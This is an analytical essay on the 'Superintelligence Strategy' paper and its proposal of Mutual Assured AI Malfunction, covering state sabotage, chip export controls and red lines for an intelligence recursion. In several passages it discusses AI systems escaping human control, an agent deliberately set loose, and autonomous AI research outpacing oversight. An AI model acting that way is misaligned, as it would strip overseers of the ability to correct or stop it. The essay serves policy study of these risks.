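# The "Superintelligence Strategy" paper and its case for deterrence over an international AGI project

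## What the paper proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how states, above all the United States, should handle the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It appeared in March 2025 in a standard version for general readers and a longer "expert version" for people who work on policy. The paper treats superintelligence as a national security problem of the same order as nuclear weapons. It argues that rival states will deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and that governments should build on this threat instead of pooling development in one joint project.

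Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warns states against racing for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and took over the rocket maker Relativity Space in the month the paper came out. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers. Meta later put $14 billion into Scale AI, and Wang now heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). In late November 2026 Wang, still Meta's chief AI officer, called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

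### The threats

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns that a rival state could gain a strategic monopoly, a lead in AI so large that the state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers, without having to fight. Nuclear weapons protect the weaker side today because it can still hit back after a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could remove that protection, for instance by finding every submarine at sea or by making missile defence reliable.

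"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the quickest route to superintelligence as an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. In AI-assisted research, by contrast, people still choose the direction and check the results. The paper's example starts with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Copying it 10,000 times would in theory provide the labour of a million researchers who never sleep. Progress is unlikely to be a million times faster, though, because the copies would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The paper assumes an overall speedup of only ten, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

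The example is an illustration, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely a tenfold speedup is. But it shows how small leads, which matter little now, would matter a great deal at that speed. At ten times today's pace, a state that started a recursion six months before its rival would have done five years' worth of work by the time the rival began.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also treats a recursion as the main threat to human control, because the research would move too fast for people to follow, let alone correct. People may also lose control slowly, as companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, until taking those decisions back is no longer practical. Or somebody may deliberately set an AI agent loose.

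Terrorists are the remaining danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people despite having rather limited expertise. An AI that could guide such a group through the hard steps of making a virus or attacking a power grid would make many more people capable of mass killing.

The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The first two each address more than one of the three threats. Deterrence is aimed at rival states, but it also bears on loss of control, because a project that escapes its makers endangers other states as much as one that succeeds, so they have reason to stop it either way. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists, though its technical safeguards are also partly meant to keep AI systems under control. Competitiveness addresses rival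 states too, in the ordinary contest for wealth and military strength that would continue even if nobody sought a monopoly.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "hands-off" for the existing position that AI developers should be left alone. Its supporters oppose mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and export controls on chips, and want American developers to keep publishing their models for anyone to download. They believe that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, so wide access does no net harm to security. The position depends on this belief, which Hendrycks and colleagues think fails in the cases that matter most. A new pathogen spreads faster than a vaccine can reach people. The computers that run water and power systems often go months or years without a security fix, because operators can't switch them off or the equipment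 is too old, so an AI that finds flaws helps the attacker first. Defenders may well have the advantage in other areas, such as well-maintained commercial software. But the hands-off position requires them to have it everywhere, since a single failure in biology could outweigh all the gains elsewhere.

At the opposite extreme is a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended in 2024. In the paper's scenario, the government would use emergency powers over industry to direct chips to a guarded compound in the desert and would gather the best researchers there, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot the site at once. The project's declared purpose would be to put the United States beyond challenge, and it would work only if China waited for that to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues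 expect China to act before then, whether it feared American success or an American accident.

The paper's objection to a Manhattan Project for AGI rests on the same premise as its proposal for deterrence, that rivals would sabotage a national project. If they would, the project is reckless and deterrence is real. Otherwise, the paper loses its case for deterrence and most of its case against the project, leaving only the risk of losing control of the AI. Its rejection of the Manhattan Project is therefore not independent evidence for its strategy.

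"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects both a voluntary moratorium and an international AGI project, in which several states, including rivals, would jointly run a single effort to develop the most advanced AI.

### Deterrence

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence expects rivals to disable its project. The name is modelled on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after a first strike. The paper uses "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike. It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, so governments need to keep it stable rather than create it. To do this, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists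 clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and placing data centres far from cities, which makes an attack on one less likely to start a wider war.

### Nonproliferation

Threats of sabotage do little to deter a terrorist group that has no data centre. For such groups, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have mostly achieved by keeping the critical ingredients from people who would misuse them. They note that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had an interest in this even as enemies, and they expect rival states to have the same interest with AI.

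Chips are the easiest ingredient of advanced AI to monitor, because few companies can make the specialised processors it runs on and a useful number of them is hard to hide. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments track high-end chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence, buyers would have to report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations.

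Because inspectors can't be everywhere, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes building some of the checks into the chips. New firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip, could let a chip confirm its own location and stop working properly where it isn't authorized to be. One way to check the location is for a server at a known site to send the chip a challenge that only that chip can sign, and measure how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This is precise enough to detect that a chip sold to Germany has ended up in East Asia. It doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer on another continent can rent it over the internet.

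A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. Hendrycks and colleagues would also guard the weights of the most capable models like classified intelligence, against both hackers and employees. They worry about publication as well as theft because nobody can recall weights once they are out. A developer who finds a dangerous ability a month after release can do nothing about the copies already made.

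The paper also proposes safeguards in AI services. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ask users for credentials before giving them access to the riskier parts of biology. The Center for AI Safety compares this to how companies that make DNA to order check those orders for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. These safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it not to refuse.

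### Chip controls in late 2026

Of these proposals, chip controls have gone furthest into law. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, and the government never enforced it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case licences for exporting certain chips to China. One of the conditions published in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

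Controls then tightened. Guidance of 31 May 2026 made clear that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain for the law firm Holland & Knight. But a company can also use chips without buying them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to that gap in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre abroad that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, and formally removes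 the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and US-headquartered companies can still receive chips in the five added countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction. The rule came out a week after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the scandal to increased concern about Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

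The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in US government usage. The term means AI of any kind, not specifically superintelligence as the paper defines it.

The licences that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes are in place, and the rule on remote access addresses a problem that location checks can't. But the paper's nonproliferation section is about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, which both Washington and Beijing want to do. The November rule is about Chinese companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by the military and intelligence uses of the models they might train. In the paper's scheme, that is closer to competition between states. The same licensing office can serve both aims, but China has no reason to help enforce a system whose main purpose is to hold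 it back.

### Competitiveness

The third part of the strategy starts from the fact that American companies design most of the best AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. A Chinese invasion or blockade of the island could cut the United States off from the main input to its AI industry, while China has been building up its own factories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the United States to make advanced chips at home, even at a higher price. They see a similar weakness in drones, which have become central to warfare, because the United States depends heavily on Chinese parts for them. They also want armed forces to bring AI into weapons, intelligence work and command.

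"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes legal duties for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf with little supervision. The duties resemble those that bind people who act for others. An agent should take reasonable care not to harm the public, should not deceive, and should stay loyal to the person it works for and keep that person informed. These general duties are meant to cover what a list of prohibitions misses, because an agent can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. It is less clear who pays when an agent breaches a duty, since the agent has no money and a developer, an operator and a user may all have been involved.

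"Superintelligence Strategy" treats political stability as part of competitiveness because a country in turmoil competes badly. The paper expects automation to put many people out of work quickly, and it calls for governments to limit the harm and spread the gains before those who lose out turn against the whole arrangement. This is the least developed part of the strategy, closer to a list of problems than to a plan.

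This part of the proposal is in some tension with deterrence. A state would want more chip factories, more military AI and a stronger AI industry whether it meant to compete fairly or was preparing a bid for monopoly, and its rivals have to guess which.

### Between low and high control

Towards the end of the expert version, a table compares low, medium and high control over AI, with the hands-off position at the low end, the paper's own strategy in the middle, and the Baruch Plan, the nuclear precedent for an international AGI project, at the high end. The middle column can make the paper's strategy look more moderate than it is. The strategy leaves each state in charge of its own AI, with no common authority above them, but it is only partly moderate because it rests on threats to disable other countries' data centres. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946,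 an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onward. There would have been inspections everywhere and penalties that no veto in the UN Security Council could block, and the United States promised to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and would not give up its veto, and the plan was never adopted.

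## Would states sabotage a rival, and would it work?

The case for MAIM depends on a forecast of how governments would behave as a rival neared superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined that forecast in December 2025. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, restates it as three premises and puts a probability on each:

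- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
- If China expects that, it will attack American AI projects and set them back by at least six months (60%).
- If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

"Nearly all its power" means the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The choice of countries is for simplicity. China could be the leader and the United States the saboteur, and Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

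Each 60% estimate assumes that the premises above it hold, so the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The remaining 75% consists of a 30% chance that China never comes to expect disempowerment, a 28% chance that it does but mounts no effective attack, and a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States carries on regardless. The last case is the most likely to end in a great-power war, and its probability is two-thirds that of MAIM working.

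These are one person's guesses, and they leave out a possibility that supports the paper's argument. A US government that expected an attack, and expected to back down in response, might never race. Deterrence would then have worked without any sabotage, but the 25% figure doesn't include that case.

The 25% also applies only to the claim that MAIM describes the world. Hendrycks and colleagues separately argue that states should keep their AI projects open to sabotage because the alternatives are worse. Neither claim implies the other, since sabotage could be likely but disastrous, or unlikely but still worth encouraging. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which claim the paper was making, and a commenter who replied on the paper's behalf agreed that it could have been clearer.

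Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't advocate attacks. But *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME op-ed that accompanied the paper, urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and to expand its cyberattack capabilities. This is advice to threaten attacks, and a threat deters only if the rival believes the government would carry it out.

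### Would China fear an American lead?

Delaney's first premise is about what Beijing believes superintelligence would do, whether or not it is right. The main reason to expect Beijing to be afraid is the intelligence recursion, which could give the United States a monopoly or end with an AI that nobody controlled. Delaney also expects China to see the danger coming, because its spies are good, American labs are not very secure, and a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to notice. But a very fast takeoff could happen before China noticed, and a very slow one might never give the United States a monopoly.

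Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a large lead would open up. In early 2025 they put China only about six months behind, after several years of fairly steady progress, and thought China could very likely steal an American model. A government that expects to copy whatever it can't build has little reason to start a conflict over it. The commenter who answered for the paper replied that even a short lead could create a large gap in capability during a recursion, and that this gap is what matters. The commenter also suggested counting theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap.

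The point about speed is good. Counting theft as maiming is less convincing, because it defends the forecast by making it easier to satisfy. Stealing a model doesn't slow the project it came from, so it wouldn't meet Delaney's six-month test, and it doesn't reduce the danger that the project escapes control. A stolen model also wouldn't necessarily let China catch up, since China has fewer chips to run it on.

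Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before its owner reacted, partly because states can keep their command systems off outside networks. A few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to deter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's similar view that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. It adds that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch, even if the fear were unjustified.

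There is little sign of that fear in China yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence itself to arrive gradually, at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney's 70% is therefore mostly a prediction that Chinese opinion will change as AI improves.

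In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that security agencies need little persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is their job even when the stakes are low. This is surely true, but it only shows that the plans would be ready. Political leaders would have to believe in the threat before they ordered an attack. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark draws the same lesson from RAND's research on preventive attack, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

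### Would China attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. An attacker that starts low gives the other side a chance to stop, and may not need to go further. Delaney's list extends to the use of nuclear weapons, with each step much less likely than the one before.

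States have sabotaged weapons programmes they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three cases: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these was between nuclear powers of comparable strength, and North Korea still developed nuclear weapons.

Fear of escalation is the main reason to doubt that China would carry out the more severe attacks. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination some years off to the risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar example to argue that threats don't have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a destructive cyberattack without saying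 exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example supports deterrence in general, but if vague threats have protected the grid, they could also protect data centres from the kind of attack that MAIM needs.

The United States has not yet spelled out such a threat for AI. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* called the lack of a clear posture against theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap, and proposed that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. Such a policy would make Delaney's second premise less likely to hold.

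Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think a visible intelligence explosion might lead a state to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Custom is a further obstacle to sabotage. Training an AI is normal business, while Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that firing missiles at a data centre was unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. On 1 March 2026, less than a year after the first of these essays, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*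 attributes damage at a third data centre, in Bahrain, to debris from a nearby strike. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the attacks knocked the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments.

Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf show that data centres are now targets and that drones can put them out of action. This gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support. But a war was already under way, and Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. A peacetime Chinese strike on American soil would be a far bigger step.

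### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why nobody can currently shield a leading AI project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. Security at most labs is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race, which would give rivals part of what they wanted from an attack.

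Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible at all, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about what an attacker has to hit. Disrupting one project might mean disabling a few very large sites, whereas keeping a whole country from superintelligence means targeting every place the work could move to. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can rebuild destroyed sites, shift training elsewhere, or learn to spread it over many locations.

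David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the most detailed case that sabotage only delays AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good version if somebody interferes. Attacks on hardware are limited too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, and AI chips are more varied and more scattered. Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies in a crisis. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying,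 cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small.

Deterrence theory distinguishes denial, which makes an unwanted act likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens harm in return even if the act succeeds. Strategists generally consider denial more stable. MAIM starts as denial because states threaten to wreck the project that alarms them. But MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays the project by some months, it won't deter a government that sees world dominance within reach. States would then have to threaten other AI projects or targets outside AI, which would be punishment and carry a much higher risk of war.

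The objection is stronger against the paper's aim of preventing loss of control than against its aim of preventing a monopoly. To prevent a monopoly, a saboteur only has to delay the leader until others catch up. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay could be enough. In Abecassis's exercises both sides stayed in the race, which is roughly the balance of power that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But a delay reduces the risk of losing control only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Otherwise, two damaged projects that both continue are no safer than two undamaged ones, and they may be less safe if each side cuts corners to make up lost time.

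In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI labs to have the highest level of computer security. Yet "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, as part of nonproliferation, that labs guard their models like classified intelligence. Perhaps a lab could keep out terrorists and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, but that would be an odd security standard to set.

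### Would the United States back down?

Delaney expects most Americans to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a race to superintelligence. If both countries survive as great powers, the United States still gets most of what it wants. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by slowing its own AI development, which a government frightened enough to attack would probably be willing to do. But the United States might not back down, because giving way to sabotage looks weak, hawks might win the argument, and Washington might think the threat is a bluff, since little has followed many of China's "final warnings".

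The premises are also in tension. In this scenario, China attacks because it believes that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate. If American leaders believe the same, they have the most to gain by pressing on. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the US government's response to artificial general intelligence, in which participants who thought it would bring a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response. Delaney's last 60% may be too high because it has to hold in a world where that belief is widespread.

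Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or suffers a maiming attack, so it might as well race and hope to succeed.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does beyond ending the project. Call that harm H, let G be the gain from getting superintelligence first, and let q be the chance that an attack ends the project. If stopping is worth zero, racing is worth (1 − q)G − qH. When H is zero, racing beats stopping for any q below 1. If attacks work four times out of five, H must be more than a quarter of G to deter the racer. If they work half the time, H must be more than G, which here is something close to control of the world.

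The RAND objection overstates the cost of stopping. Under MAIM, a state would have to give up its bid for monopoly but could keep its data centres and its ordinary AI industry. An attack might destroy both, so H is above zero even without deliberate punishment, though it may not be large enough to deter the state.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. It can steer the racer away from the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, and it forces the racer to spend money on protection instead of research. If the racer refuses every demand for transparency, its rivals learn what it intends and can consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, that threats slow the race down. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and doubt that any state would make an all-out bid if it expected such a response. But the "sober next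 steps" go beyond sabotage and look a lot like the punishment that worries Abecassis.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven things that made MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt. The table sets their verdicts beside the replies that defenders of MAIM have given or could draw from the paper's argument.

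| What made MAD work | Does MAIM have it? | Answer for MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | A recursion can serve as one |
| Attacks that everyone can see coming | No, projects may be hard to observe | Inspections can help |
| Certainty about who attacked | No | Preemption doesn't need it |
| Forces that survive a first strike | In doubt | Preemption doesn't need them |
| A response almost sure to succeed | In doubt, sabotage may fail | Today's projects are exposed |
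| Weapons that don't escape control | In doubt, AI might | This gives rivals more reason to act |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Not yet | Norms will change |

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important answer is that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it works by preemption, stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a bomb. A state that disables a dangerous project doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody finds out who did it.

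This deals with two rows of the table fairly well, but anonymous sabotage can't warn a rival. Elsewhere in the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. That requires the rival to know that it was attacked, by whom and why. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason will probably just restart it.

Preemption also puts states under time pressure. MAD was relatively calm because, as Mazarr argues, the certainty of retaliation made striking first pointless, so neither side had to hurry. Under MAIM, a state that waits may find that its rival has finished its project or moved it out of reach. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and say that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it.

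They also reject the RAND researchers' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the bid for total dominance is the aggression, and sabotage is self-defence. But a bid for dominance may look like ordinary business to those making it. By their own account, most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If a recursion alone counts as aggression, American companies are already preparing an act of aggression, whether or not their government intends one.

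### Should states keep their projects vulnerable?

Somebody who accepts Delaney's 25% still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than an American one. Somebody who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some physical strikes to get one, but somebody who expects a nuclear winter would not.

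The two sides also differ in their practical advice. Supporters of MAIM would keep data centres remote and vulnerable to disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja see this shared vulnerability as a basis for later agreements. RAND instead proposes making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their own. David Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that could survive an attack.

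Hendrycks and Khoja object that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic. They are probably right if a lead can become decisive within months, because a rival would then see bunkers as preparation for a monopoly. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will come slowly and unevenly, protection is harmless, and the larger danger is that a government will attack over a lead that would never have been decisive.

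## When would a state know it had to act?

A government willing and able to sabotage a rival would still have to decide when to start. Attacking too early would hit an ordinary business and risk a needless war, but if the government waits too long, the rival may already have what the attack was meant to prevent. MAIM therefore requires a red line, a stated threshold of AI development that would trigger a response from rivals, and governments that can tell when someone has crossed it.

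### A recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja set the threshold for action at an intelligence recursion, and think that fully autonomous AI research in a rival state would clearly warrant disruption. This is a good choice because a single threshold covers two dangers, monopoly and loss of control. A recursion is also something a laboratory does, so it is more definite than a label such as "AGI". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations.

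The difficulty is the word "fully". Suppose a laboratory's AIs do half of its research today and take over another two percentage points every month. Suppose also that they do their share ten times as fast as people would, in line with the overall speedup that "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes for a recursion. If the AIs' share is s, the laboratory moves at 1 / ((1 − s) + s/10) times human pace. That is 1.8 times human pace at the start, 5.3 times after 20 months, when the AIs do 90% of the work, and ten times five months later, when they do all of it.

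A laboratory that stopped at 90% automation would have more than half the speed of a recursion without crossing the line. But more than half of the acceleration comes in the last five months, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right to look for danger near the end of the process, though they can't expect a dramatic change on the day the last human job disappears.

*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI describe the training of new models as increasingly automated. An OpenAI employee said in September that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them. By the definition in "Superintelligence Strategy", this is still AI-assisted research, because people choose the direction. But the distinction now depends heavily on that one job,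 and a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to find out who is really doing it, since a researcher could be formally in charge while approving every proposal an AI writes.

Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, calls this problem "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. It is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. With AI, it can happen without a government planning it, because companies automate their research gradually anyway. A rival that wanted to strike in the 23rd month of the example would have to explain why it had not done so in the 22nd.

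Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line needn't be precise. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Rivals could start from a vague line and clarify it over time by telling each other how they would respond to particular developments. A lot of diplomacy works this way, but laws rely on courts to decide what "reasonable" means after hearing both sides, and no court has that authority over the United States and China.

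Ambiguity can deter when a rival knows what it must not do and is unsure only about the punishment. It deters much less when neither side can tell whether the forbidden act has happened. The United States doesn't say whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everybody would notice an invasion. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example, the American power grid, is similar, because nobody could miss a national blackout. A recursion, however, might look from outside like ordinary heavy use of a data centre.

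### Could the line come earlier?

A line drawn at full automation also leaves little time to act. Abecassis describes the deployment of AIs capable of a recursion as the last point at which a rival could react. The same systems might be writing software one month and designing a weapon against a nuclear arsenal soon after. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack, so a rival that waits too long may be unable to carry out its threat.

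How much a late warning matters depends on how fast a recursion moves. Abecassis finds it plausible that one could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think gives rivals plenty of time. But months may be less time than it seems. Suppose an agency needs two months to confirm that a recursion is under way, and its leaders need another month to agree on what to do. If the rival's research runs at ten times today's pace, those three months are enough for work that would now take two and a half years. Starting with mild sabotage and waiting for the rival to respond would take even longer.

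One remedy is to base the threshold on a model's capabilities, so that a state could act before anyone uses the model to develop its successor. An appendix to "Superintelligence Strategy" lists some "critical capabilities" that could serve, including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. Abecassis doubts that this would work, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A company that wants a better programmer will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it wasn't trying to. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, so one that tests below the threshold in March could cross it in June. A foreign government would have to track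 these changes from outside, partly by interpreting spies' reports about the mood among developers.

Abecassis would therefore move the line back much further, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The underlying idea is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both proposals need a stage of development that outsiders can observe and interrupt. Factories and data centres suit this better than research does because they take years to build, are hard to hide, and can be held to a numerical size limit that outsiders can check.

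Such a line would stop much more than superintelligence. Abecassis accepts that it would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its other benefits. A limit on chips that could run a recursion would also restrict drug research and ordinary chatbots, which can use the same chips. "Superintelligence Strategy" aims to keep most of those benefits while deterring only the destabilising projects, so adopting this line would replace its strategy rather than repair it.

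The line would also have to apply to things that already exist, such as running data centres. Strategists since Thomas Schelling have generally thought it harder to threaten a country into giving something up than to deter it from building it, because giving it up means backing down in public. An earlier line would have been easiest to enforce before the companies on both sides built what it forbids.

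### What a rival can observe

Wherever the line is, states have to watch for rivals crossing it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to doing so: the signs that spies can count are poor guides to progress, progress can be too fast to follow, the work is spread over many places, and spying is itself a provocation.

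The signs a state can count are chips, computing power and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This supports Arnold's point, but DeepSeek was catching up at low cost, whereas a recursion of the kind the paper describes needs enough chips to run thousands of copies of an AI and their experiments. A rival that watches the chips is therefore more likely to see a recursion where there is none than to miss a real one. In Arnold's example of such a false alarm, American analysts notice China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national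 cloud computing service.

Speed makes both mistakes more dangerous, because it leaves less time to check an alarming report. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence. The case for striking first is weaker than with nuclear missiles, because wrecking a rival's data centre doesn't disarm the hackers or missile crews who would wreck yours. But it does keep the rival from pulling ahead while your own project is down, which may be reason enough to strike.

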